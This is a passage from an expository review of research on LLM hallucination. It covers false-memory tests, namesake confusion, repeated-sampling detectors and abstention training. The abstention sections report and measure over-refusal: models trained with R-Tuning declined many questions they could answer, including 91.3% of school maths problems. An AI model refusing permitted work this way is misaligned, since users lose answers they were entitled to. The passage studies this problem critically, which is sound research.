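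A different test, named after James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, uses related words. People study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" and often remember "sleep", which was not on it. They accepted the missing word about 55% of the time in one published study and 70% in another. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 12 lists to six open models and asked about individual words using 30 wordings of the prompt. The table also includes Cao and colleagues' result for GPT-4.1.

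| Model | Accepted the missing related word | Accepted other unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as showing the human effect, but related words raised its error rate by only six points. The two smaller open models they tested rejected every word missing from the list. De Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not susceptible, and their figures support this for words on a list. Qwen2 7B made many mistakes, but no more on related words than on others, so it shows no sign of this kind of false memory. Overall, the models' false memories of related words are weak or absent. The evidence that models accept recombined pairs is strong but comes mainly from one model.

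### False memories without a text generator

Two papers from one group of researchers report the related-word error at a nearly human rate, but in an embedding model rather than a model that generates text. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), Barman, Starenky and colleagues embedded 24 published word lists with one such model. They counted a related word missing from a list as remembered if its similarity to the studied words exceeded a threshold, which they set so that no unrelated word passed. The rate of false memories was 0.583, compared with about 0.55 in people.

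A rate of 0.583 means 14 of the 24 missing words, so one word more or less would change it by about four percentage points. The match also depends on the system. A second paper, *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), reports a rate of 0.208, or five words, on the same test for a memory that links texts in a network and uses a different embedding model. If the right human figure is 70%, neither system is especially close. The closeness of 0.583 to one human average is therefore weak evidence that people and embedding models share a mechanism.

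The second paper's theorem is more general. Suppose a system accepts an item when its score, a weighted sum of the item's numbers, exceeds a threshold. If the numbers for "sleep" are an exact average of those for the studied words, its score is the same average of their scores. That average can't be lower than the lowest of their scores, so any such system that accepts all the studied words also accepts "sleep".

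A similar argument applies to recombined parts, although the paper doesn't make it. Suppose a checker scores a biography by adding one number for its birth year and another for its city. Swapping the cellist's and the chemist's cities produces two false biographies with the same four parts as the two true ones, so each pair has the same total score. If both true biographies reach the threshold, at least one of the false ones must too. To reject both false ones while accepting the true ones, the checker has to represent which year belongs with which city. This is why FActScore fails to penalise blends.

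When Barman and colleagues ran the word-list test on a language model that could see the lists, it made no false-memory errors. They say the vulnerability remains in the model's internal states, and that the model overrides it by explicitly checking the list. This makes the broader claim hard to refute, since errors could be attributed to the geometry and correct answers to a workaround. The workaround doesn't seem to require step-by-step reasoning. De Langis and colleagues excluded reasoning models and step-by-step prompts, and the larger models still made almost no errors.

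### Why list tests say little about facts learned in training

A model can look for the word "sleep" in the list when the list is in its prompt, but when it answers from its weights, it has only the associations left by training. Success on the word-list test therefore doesn't predict success at telling apart two people whose facts are in the weights. Retrieved pages are a middle case, because the model can reread them but still has to work out which person each fact concerns.

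The related-word test also leaves out what makes namesakes difficult, which is that their names are identical. "Sleep" and "bed" are different strings, so a program that matches exact words can tell them apart. The keyword search that Barman and colleagues tested produced no false memories, although it was poor at finding texts by meaning. But two people called Odile Tarnbrook match the same search exactly, and keyword search did badly on the lesser-known person in Chen and colleagues' tests of shared names.

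*The Price of Meaning* does report one result about facts stored in a model's weights. Barman and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, the set of questions about more and less popular subjects, and counted the similar items, or close neighbours, around each question. Accuracy was 100% with fewer than 50 close neighbours, 25.7% with 50 to 200, 17.0% with 200 to 500 and 11.3% with more than 1,000. Interference from similar knowledge could explain this drop, but so could PopQA's use of one fixed wording for each kind of fact, because questions of a common kind may both have more neighbours and be harder. A perfect score from such a small model also suggests that the first group contained few questions. The neighbours are similar in meaning and don't have to share a name.

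### Where the errors match

Human conjunction errors and model blends both combine parts that are each correct somewhere, and GPT-4.1 accepted recombined pairs as people do. People and models also behave roughly alike when they produce text themselves. The students who recalled sentences recombined old nouns six times as often as they introduced new ones, and in the biographies that Chiang and Lee collected from the smaller Llama, facts about another namesake outnumbered facts that no page supported. However, the prompt told Llama to use only the supplied passages, which would produce such a ratio whatever the mechanism.

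People can make conjunction errors without a shared cue. Students who studied nonsense words with no syllable in common still accepted recombinations of their syllables as words they had studied. The explanation for blended biographies, by contrast, depends on the shared name. Nobody has compared how often a model mixes up two similar people with the same name and two with different names, when it learned about all of them in training.

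**Familiarity without recollection.** The known-entity signal found in some models seems to be a better counterpart to familiarity when a model invents details than when it blends two people. The signal can be active when the model lacks the fact a user wants, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku it suppressed a refusal. In the false fame experiments, the familiar name belonged to nobody famous, and the students had only a list to recollect. A model that gives the cellist's birth year has correctly retrieved a fact about a real woman. This is closer to recollecting the wrong person than to recollecting no one, and Jacoby's two processes don't describe it well.

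Researchers could test directly for false fame in models by training a model on texts that mention invented names without saying anything about the people, then checking whether it becomes less likely to answer "I don't know" when asked about them. If a few mentions have this effect, familiarity alone can suppress a refusal. The known-entity studies used names that differed in how much information the model had learned about them, so they can't separate the effect of mentions from the effect of facts.

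**Interference from shared cues.** This comparison has the best data. People and GPT-4.1 both accept more false statements when more facts share a cue (a larger "fan"). Response speed, the classic measure in people, has no simple equivalent in a standard language model, which does about the same amount of computation for each token regardless of the question's difficulty. Fan experiments also use facts that can all be true of one person, such as a lawyer who visits several places, whereas the facts about two namesakes form two sets that belong to different people. A model that has learned these sets could use one fact to find the others in the same set, but existing fan tests don't show whether models do this.

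People in the false-fame experiments once knew where they had read a name but later failed to recall the source. A language model may never have stored the source, because pretraining doesn't require it to record which document a fact came from, although words such as "Leeds" or "soil" can remain associated with the fact and partly serve the same purpose. Asking people for a source helps because they may still be able to recall it, whereas a closed-book model may just generate a plausible one.

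Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested a narrower kind of source memory, whether a model can tell its own words from the user's. Six models saw complete word pairs or supplied the second word themselves. When asked for the source immediately, they identified their own words every time. When asked after a whole block of pairs, without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the user's words and 38% of their own, an average of 57%, which is not far above guessing. They attributed most words to the user, and people show a similar bias on such material. In the delayed test, the models' confidence didn't predict whether they were right.

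So models can fail to identify a source within one conversation. But Ranjan and colleagues tested whether models could identify who had supplied a word, while a namesake error is a mistake about which person a fact describes. A model could correctly identify the user's documents as the source of a fact and still attach the fact to the wrong Tarnbrook.

Similar errors don't establish a similar cause in any of these comparisons. Cao and colleagues say so, and note that memory theories with incompatible assumptions can predict the same results. Barman and colleagues claim more than their word-list evidence supports. They write that their results "are not an analogy" and that biological and artificial memory fail under the same geometric constraints, but the effect disappeared when they tested a language model with access to the lists.

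### An experiment to test the comparison

To test whether models make conjunction errors about namesakes, researchers would need to put both people into the training data and then run the comparison that Reinitz and colleagues ran on faces. They could use the design suggested earlier for the overshadowing experiments and train a model on short biographies of several hundred pairs of invented people, with the two people sharing a name in half of the pairs. Both people would appear equally often in some pairs, while in others one would appear nine times as often as the other.

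The test would then present statements that combine two details. If the Tarnbrooks were one of the invented pairs, the statements might look like this.

| Statement about an Odile Tarnbrook | Kind of item |
|---|---|
| Born in 1931 and worked in Vienna | True of the cellist |
| Born in 1931 and worked in Leeds | Recombined from both women |
| Born in 1931 and worked in Porto | Half new |
| Born in 1950 and worked in Porto | Wholly new |

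The "new" details, the year 1950 and the city of Porto, should occur in the training text as often as the other details, but only in biographies of people with other names. If they were rarer, the model could reject them just for being unfamiliar. The recombined statement is false for both women, so this test distinguishes blends from substitutions.

The researchers would ask the model whether each statement is true and record the log-odds of "true" against "false". If the model accepts recombined statements much more often than half-new ones, and half-new ones only slightly more often than wholly new ones, it reproduces the pattern found with faces. Evenly spaced log-odds would instead suggest that familiarity adds up detail by detail. A model that has learned which details belong together would reject all three kinds of false statement.

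The pairs with different names are the control. If the model accepts recombined statements about them as often as it does for pairs who share a name, it is confusing similar people in general. If it accepts such statements only for pairs who share a name, even when both people appear equally often, then a shared name is enough to cause blending without a difference in fame.

The model should also write biographies, because accepting a false statement is different from producing one. Any blends would show that it had not kept describing the same person from one detail to the next.

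To link these results to the earlier tests, researchers would put the same biographies in the prompt of a model that had not trained on them. If the errors largely disappear, the list tests measure an ability that doesn't carry over to facts stored in the weights. Human participants could study a smaller set, perhaps a dozen pairs, and take the same test immediately and again a day later. Attributing each person's biographies to a different fictional magazine would add a test of source memory. The participants and the trained model would sometimes have to name the magazine before answering. If this reduced errors only in the participants, the model had probably not stored the source in a usable form.

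The researchers would need to train the model several times, with different random starting points and different assignments of names to biographies. Asking one trained model a thousand questions is more like asking one student a thousand questions than asking a thousand students one question each. Reinitz and colleagues could generalise from their last face experiment because 48 people took part.

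## Repeated sampling as a test for mistaken identity

Probes need access to a model's weights, but anyone can ask a chatbot the same question ten times. Several detectors use this method, assuming that a model's answers will agree when it has learned the answer and vary when it has not. That assumption fails when the model consistently describes the famous namesake instead of the obscure person, because the wrong answers also agree.

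### Sampling and temperature

The software that runs a model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If token i has probability p_i at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

Lower temperatures favour the likeliest token more strongly, and at 0 the software always picks it, so asking again tells the user almost nothing.

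In the earlier example, at a temperature of 1, the cellist's birth year, 1931, had a probability of 0.9 and the soil chemist's, 1974, had a probability of 0.1, so one answer in ten gives the chemist's year. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the chemist's year falls to 0.1²/(0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.2%, so it appears in only about one answer in 80.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tested repeated sampling on biographies. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, at a temperature of 0, and then 20 more versions of each at a temperature of 1. In the most accurate variant of their method, they asked ChatGPT whether each of the 20 versions supported each sentence of the original passage. A "no" counted as 1, a "yes" as 0 and any other answer as 0.5, and the sentence's score was the average.

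Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so random flagging scores 73.0 on a measure of how well a detector ranks wrong sentences above right ones. The sampling method scored 93.4, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. Four versions worked nearly as well as 20, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.78 respectively with human ratings of whole passages. For a passage of average length, eight sentences, 20 versions take 180 calls (20 to write and 160 to check), whereas four take 36.

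To keep very obscure people out of their test, Manakul and colleagues drew their subjects from the longest fifth of the Wikipedia articles in their source. Even so, 32 of the 238 passages had nothing to do with the real subject. The researchers describe these passages as entirely fabricated, but they don't report checking whether any were accurate biographies of a namesake, which would also have nothing to do with the subject.

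Replacing the 20 versions with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article raised the score from 53.2 to 65.3 on the harder task of finding the completely wrong sentences in the other 206 passages. Random flagging scores 29.7. An outside source should help even more with substitutions, because a page about the chemist contradicts the cellist's biography no matter how often the model repeats it.

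### Semantic entropy

Two samples can give the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group sampled answers by meaning before they measure how much the answers vary. Two answers go into one group if each implies the other. If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, the semantic entropy is

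SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over all groups.

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of samples that fall in the group. Here is the calculation for ten answers to "When was Odile Tarnbrook born?".

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1931 | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| Six 1931, four 1974 | −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Ten different years | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 |

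Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, using five sets of questions and six models. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording.

Biographies needed a less direct method, because two versions of a biography may simply mention different facts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A program split the biographies into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions. This score picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. Each claim took 20 calls, two to write the questions and 18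 to answer them, so an average biography took about 143.

This design can miss mistaken identity because GPT-4's prompt for each question includes the biography up to that point. If the text has already introduced Odile Tarnbrook as a cellist born in 1931, the new answers will probably concern the cellist too, even if starting a new biography would sometimes have produced the chemist. The procedure therefore tests the model's confidence in facts about the cellist, but not its confidence that the cellist is the right person.

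Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answers change from one random sample to the next. They say their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

### Why a steady substitution passes

Suppose a model describes the famous bearer of a name 97% of the time. The probability that ten samples all describe him is 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. When they all do, the semantic entropy is 0, the best possible score, even though the answer is wrong for a user who meant somebody else. The table shows how this changes as the 97% figure varies.

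| Share of answers about the famous person | Chance that ten samples all describe him | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the other person |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 97% | 74% | 99 |
| 99% | 90% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 2,995 |

The last row corresponds to the earlier example of a chemist with ten documents and a film star with 9,990. Drawing more samples is not a practical remedy in that case. Lowering the temperature makes the obscure person appear even less often. If one token determines which person the answer describes, a 97% preference for the famous person at a temperature of 1 becomes 99.9% at 0.5.

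Even when some of the samples describe the other person, a detector may not flag the problem. Nine answers about the cellist and one about the chemist give an entropy of only 0.33. Taking the most common answer, a popular way to make models more accurate, would discard the chemist's biography, which is the one the user wanted.

When the prompt contains only the name, entropy can't distinguish right answers from substitutions, for the same reason that a detector that uses the model's internal states can't.

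### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies consistent errors in general. It classes an error as self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature 0 is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing, and all other errors as inconsistent.

One study tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. It counted inconsistent errors and self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer across repeated samples. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. If the pattern holds for newer models, sampling should miss a larger share of the errors in large models than in small ones.

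Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. With the birth-year probabilities of 0.9 for 1931 and 0.1 for the other year, the chance that all 15 samples give 1931 is 83% at a temperature of 0.5, but only 21% at a temperature of 1. Some of the errors Tan and colleagues call self-consistent might therefore have varied across samples at the higher temperature that Farquhar and colleagues used.

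Tan and colleagues then compared detectors on the two kinds of error. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the model's own internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
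| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The result in the top row follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. When every sample agrees on an error, the entropy is near 0, and no correct answer can have a much lower entropy. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples, yet they still did worse on self-consistent errors.

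For the bottom row, a second model read the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its internal states gave a second error score. The final score is a weighted average of the two. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models rarely make the same mistake consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

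Some of the gain probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the science questions, its own probe scored 0.825. Using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the second model raised the score to 0.845, and using a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave the first model's probe no weight.

The 9.6% may be too optimistic for namesakes. A mistake about a science question can come from a quirk of one model, but models associate the name mostly with the cellist because more people have written about her. Developers train their models on much the same web pages, so two models could easily make the same substitution. Nobody appears to have measured how often they do.

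### Later tests of the sampling methods

Semantic entropy can also do poorly on questions that were not selected for consistent errors. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Mistral-7B on seven sets of questions, where semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595 and SelfCheckGPT-style checks had 0.579. A classifier that combined 31 signals, including whether the answer survives a rewording of the question, reached 0.812. It took nearly 30 calls per question, and a five-call version reached 0.780.

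These figures are hard to carry over to other settings. Within each set of questions, the combined classifier scored only 0.54 to 0.75. The error rate ranged from 27% on one set to 85% on another, so part of the pooled score may reflect recognising which kind of question is hard. Another measure of how answers cluster scored 0.28, far below guessing. Reversing it would have given 0.72 and beaten semantic entropy. This odd result suggests a problem with the data or labels. Bera and colleagues marked an answer wrong if its wording was not similar enough to a reference answer, which can penalise a correct answer written as a full sentence.

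On questions with no right answer, Mistral-7B kept inventing answers without any sign of uncertainty, and the combined classifier scored only 0.56. This result bears on substitutions because, for the model, a question about a person it has never encountered is much like a question with no answer.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, found that detectors trained on a model's internal states outperformed both sampling methods in five languages. The comparison somewhat favours the internal detectors, because they learned from labelled answers of the same kind as the test, and the version of SelfCheckGPT tested only compared word sequences.

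With ten sampled answers, semantic entropy can require comparing the meanings of up to 45 pairs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) matched the accuracy of semantic entropy with 59% of the samples, about six instead of ten. Its estimate also uses the probability of each sampled answer, because even a single answer with a low probability implies that the model could have produced a different one.

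For detecting namesake errors, seeing the probabilities is more useful than saving samples. If a model gives 1931 a probability of 0.97, the missing 3% is visible at once, whereas ten samples would usually all return 1931. But the method needs the probabilities, which some commercial products withhold. Ciosek and colleagues also vary the number of samples, drawing more for prompts whose entropy is uncertain. This rule would probably stop sampling early when a model consistently substitutes the famous person.

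### When the answers split because the question is ambiguous

Manakul and colleagues explain their idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", it will spread its probabilities over many words and is likely to write something false. But a model that has learned a great deal about a dozen men called John Smith could spread its probabilities in the same way, so the example illustrates an ambiguous name at least as well as it illustrates a lack of information.

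A 6–4 split has the same problem. The model may have learned about both Tarnbrooks and alternate between them, or it may have learned about only one and alternate between two birth years for her. The entropy is 0.67 in both cases, but the model should ask which woman the user means in the first and say that it isn't sure in the second.

To separate such cases, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and one lacks the detail needed to identify its subject, so the right response is to ask for clarification. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, scoring each measure by how well rejecting the most uncertain answers removes errors. A score of 1 is the best possible,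 and 0 is no better than rejecting at random. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on the clear questions alone to 0.444 with the ambiguous ones mixed in, and every other measure declined too.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos also tested semantic entropy on two existing sets of questions in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). With Qwen3-14B, it scored 0.641 on TriviaQA, where most questions are clear, and 0.421 on AmbigQA, where over half are ambiguous. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so ambiguity may not explain the whole gap. The researchers summarise a stronger result by Tomov and colleagues, who found that measures based on consistency performed close to guessing on ambiguous questions.

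Staliūnaitė and colleagues added a second program that estimates whether a question is ambiguous, and used its estimate to decide how to treat uncertainty. This raised the AmbigQA score from 0.421 to 0.513. When they used the true labels instead of the estimates, the score rose only to 0.471, so about half of the gain seems to come from something other than knowing which questions are ambiguous.

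They also found that the number of different answers Llama-3.1-8B gave barely distinguished ambiguous from clear questions in AmbigQA (AUROC 0.54, where 0.5 is chance). Counting different answers is therefore a poor way to detect that two people share a name.

*MAQA* (2024), by contrast, found that ambiguous questions hurt measures of uncertainty less than questions with several right answers did, because most ambiguous questions still ask for a single answer. That would be little help to the soil chemist. If a model consistently answers one reading of a question, the measure looks reliable on a test that accepts any reading, but a user who meant the other reading gets no warning.

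Earlier methods have a model write several clarified versions of a question, answer each one and compare the answers. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) suggest skipping the answers and instead grouping the clarified versions that mean the same, then calculating the entropy of the groups. For "When was Odile Tarnbrook born?", a model might write one version about the cellist and one about the chemist, which gives an entropy of 0.69 if both count equally.

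Comparing answers can hide an ambiguity completely. Suppose a model knows only the cellist's birth year, 1931, and also gives it for the chemist who shares her name. Both clarified questions then produce 1931, so the measured ambiguity is 0, even though the list of interpretations would still include both women.

In tests on written questions, questions about images and database queries, the new method detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that use answers. It also needed 2.2 to 3.5 times fewer calls, which is the better argument for using it, since the gain in AUROC is small and 0.633 is not a strong result. The method depends on the model including the chemist when it lists the interpretations of her name, and the model may list only the cellist.

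### A sampling procedure for namesakes

These methods can be combined into a test that looks for different people in the answers, rather than just variation between answers. No one appears to have tested the whole procedure. The costs are based on ten biographies per round and one call to extract and compare the details.

| Step | Calls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sample ten biographies from the name alone | 10 | Manakul and colleagues tested this on errors in general |
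| Compare birth year, place and occupation | 1 | Proposal; Farquhar and colleagues compared answers about single claims |
| Add an identifying detail, sample ten more and compare | 11 | Proposal |
| Ask how many people have the name | 1 | Proposal; Nahum and colleagues tested listing interpretations |
| Repeat everything with another model | 23 | Tan and colleagues tested a second model's internal states, not its answers |

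The total is 46 calls. With four biographies per round, which was nearly enough for SelfCheckGPT, it falls to 22.

Each biography should come from a new conversation at a temperature of 1, so that the choice of person is sampled anew each time. If the product searches the web, the user should turn search off or remember that every sample may rely on the same misleading page. The Munich overviews, for example, repeated the same central confusion for three weeks.

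Birth year, place and occupation are useful because most biographies mention them and namesakes usually differ in at least one. These details need to be compared in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose six biographies say 1931 and four say 1974, and six say Vienna and four say Leeds. Each detail has an entropy of 0.67. If 1931 always appears with Vienna and 1974 with Leeds, the pairs also have an entropy of 0.67, and the model is alternating between two people without mixing their details. If instead four biographies combine 1931 with Vienna and the other three combinations appear twice each, the pairs have an entropy of 1.33, and the model is mixing the two lives. D-FActScore also groups facts by person, but it does so within one text and uses a reference source, while this test compares ten texts without one.

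Adding a detail to the prompt matters most when every biography in the first round agrees. This step reverses the earlier experiments, which removed a detail to see whether it had any effect. Suppose the model picks the cellist 97% of the time, and adding "soil chemist" multiplies the chemist's odds by 100, the strongest effect assumed in the earlier example. Her share then rises from 3% to 76%. About eight of the ten new biographies would describe her, while the first round would probably have contained none that did.

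The second round can be read as follows, if the first ten biographies all described the cellist.

| Ten biographies of "the soil chemist Odile Tarnbrook" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A chemist with the same dates and places each time | The model knows both women, and the name alone leads to the cellist |
| The cellist again | The model ignores the detail and substitutes the cellist |
| A chemist born in 1931 who worked in Vienna | The model attaches the new profession to the cellist's life, which is a blend |
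| A chemist with different dates and places each time | The model has no facts about the chemist and invents them |
| Mostly statements that it doesn't know her | The model recognises that the cellist's facts don't apply |

Semantic entropy would give the blend in the third row a perfect score, because all ten samples agree. Comparing the two rounds exposes the blend, because the profession changes but the birth year does not. Two women with the same name could share a birth year by coincidence, but they are unlikely to share both the year and the city.

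A reasonable first step could be to ask the model how many people have the name, which takes a single call. The count may be too low or too high. A model with information about only the cellist will answer one, and a model trained to be helpful may invent a second person. Asking for each person's birth year and occupation, and repeating the question a few times, would expose some of the invented people.

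The other model should come from a different developer, but similar training data could still lead both to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Disagreement is more useful. If one model consistently describes a cellist and the other a chemist, two people probably share the name, regardless of the number either model gives when asked how many there are.

The procedure fails if the user supplies only a name and neither model has learned anything about the person the user means. All 46 calls could then return descriptions of the cellist. A web search for the name would be cheaper and more likely to turn up the chemist, if she has a web page.

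Researchers could test the procedure on three groups of people whose facts they know: obscure people with famous namesakes, equally obscure people with unique names, and the famous namesakes. In the first group, warnings about a second person should coincide with answers that describe the famous person instead or blend the two. In the unique-name group, such warnings would be false alarms. Researchers could use the famous group to measure how often the added detail changes a correct answer.

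## Training models to decline, hedge or ask which person is meant

The sampling procedure takes up to 46 calls and leaves the user to interpret the answers. Developers could instead train a model to decline to answer, express doubt or ask which person the user means. Most of the research concerns declining, which researchers call abstention.

### Labelling what a model doesn't know

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) describe an early version of the method. They put every training question to a pretrained model and compared its replies with the correct answers. In one variant, they kept the correct answers to questions the model got right, replaced the other answers with phrases such as "It is not known", and fine-tuned the model on the result. When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, a model with ordinary fine-tuning answered New York, while the retrained one replied "It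 is not known." He was born in Miami, so the second reply avoided a fabrication, but a reader who took it literally would wrongly conclude that nobody knows.

The table shows how this variant affected LLaMA-13B's performance on short factual questions, such as which country someone is a citizen of. The percentages are calculated from the published accuracy and answer rates.

| Questions | Fine-tuning | Right | Wrong | Declined |
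|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same domains as in training | Ordinary | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Same domains as in training | R-Tuning | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| New domains | Ordinary | 41.8% | 58.2% | 0% |
| New domains | R-Tuning | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |

In domains that appeared in training, the method lost about one correct answer for each error it avoided. The tradeoff was better in new domains, where wrong answers fell by 51 points and correct answers fell by 19.

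Many of the refusals were unnecessary, a problem that researchers call over-refusal. The model with ordinary fine-tuning answered 66.5% of the questions in the first group correctly, while R-Tuning attempted only 44.0%. R-Tuning therefore declined some questions that the other model got right, and these made up at least 22.5% of the group and 40% of R-Tuning's refusals. The pretrained model had answered only about one in eight of the declined questions correctly. Fine-tuning probably made such questions easier, but the labels still reflected what the model could do beforehand.

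The choice of which examples to label "I don't know" matters, as Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that fine-tuning teaches a model few of the facts it lacks, but does teach it how to respond to unfamiliar questions. In a multiple-choice test, they made B or C the answer to every unfamiliar training question. Llama 2 7B then became more likely to choose B or C on other unfamiliar questions.

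When researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know" in the training data, the model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they spread the same number of labels across both familiar and unfamiliar questions, its refusals no longer depended on familiarity.

A model that answers only "I don't know" when asked for a biography leaves out the facts it does know. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, giving the model two points for each true fact and subtracting three for each false one. Running FActScore on every draft was too slow, so they used a second model to estimate the points.

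The average share of true facts was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with a scoring model trained on GPT-3.5's texts, and 64% with one trained on Llama's own texts. The first scoring model rated unfamiliar claims too highly. FActScore, which can miss blends, provided the labels for both scoring models, so training with either one could even reward blends.

### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

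Abstention training conflicts with how most tests grade models. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

They propose telling the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then earns on average

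p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it expects to earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60%, it expects to lose 0.6 points and should decline. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but by its own formula a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

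Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on how heavily the test penalizes wrong answers. One model can adapt to any penalty it is told about, but when the penalty is unstated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on what the penalty happens to be. Without a stated threshold, models seem to apply one of their own. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. That threshold would be sensible if a wrong answer lost 0.63 points.

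### Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built a similar penalty into training. A right answer scores 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The training program samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, it reinforces the admissions. If the reward were −1 for everything except a right answer, all the replies in that group would score the same, and the model would learn nothing from them.

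Wei and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on that set and three others. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
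| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL declined about equally often, but TruthRL kept far more of the right answers, so it was better at choosing what to decline. TruthRL was less successful with Qwen2.5-7B, where wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% but right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

The researchers also tried giving half a point for declining, which raises the break-even confidence to 75%. In a test with retrieval, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8% and right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%, a loss of 1.7 right answers for each error avoided.

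Over-refusal is clearest on unfamiliar kinds of question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained with R-Tuning declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The same model trained with TruthRL instead declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

Several successors from 2026 adjust the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. *KARL* (2026) argues that earlier rewards, including TruthRL's, still make models refuse too often and reduce their accuracy.

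*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, sets the reward for declining separately for each question. Declining earns about 0.8 on a question the untrained agent answers correctly 20% of the time, and about 0.1 on one it answers correctly 90% of the time. Further adjustments keep the agent from declining every question.

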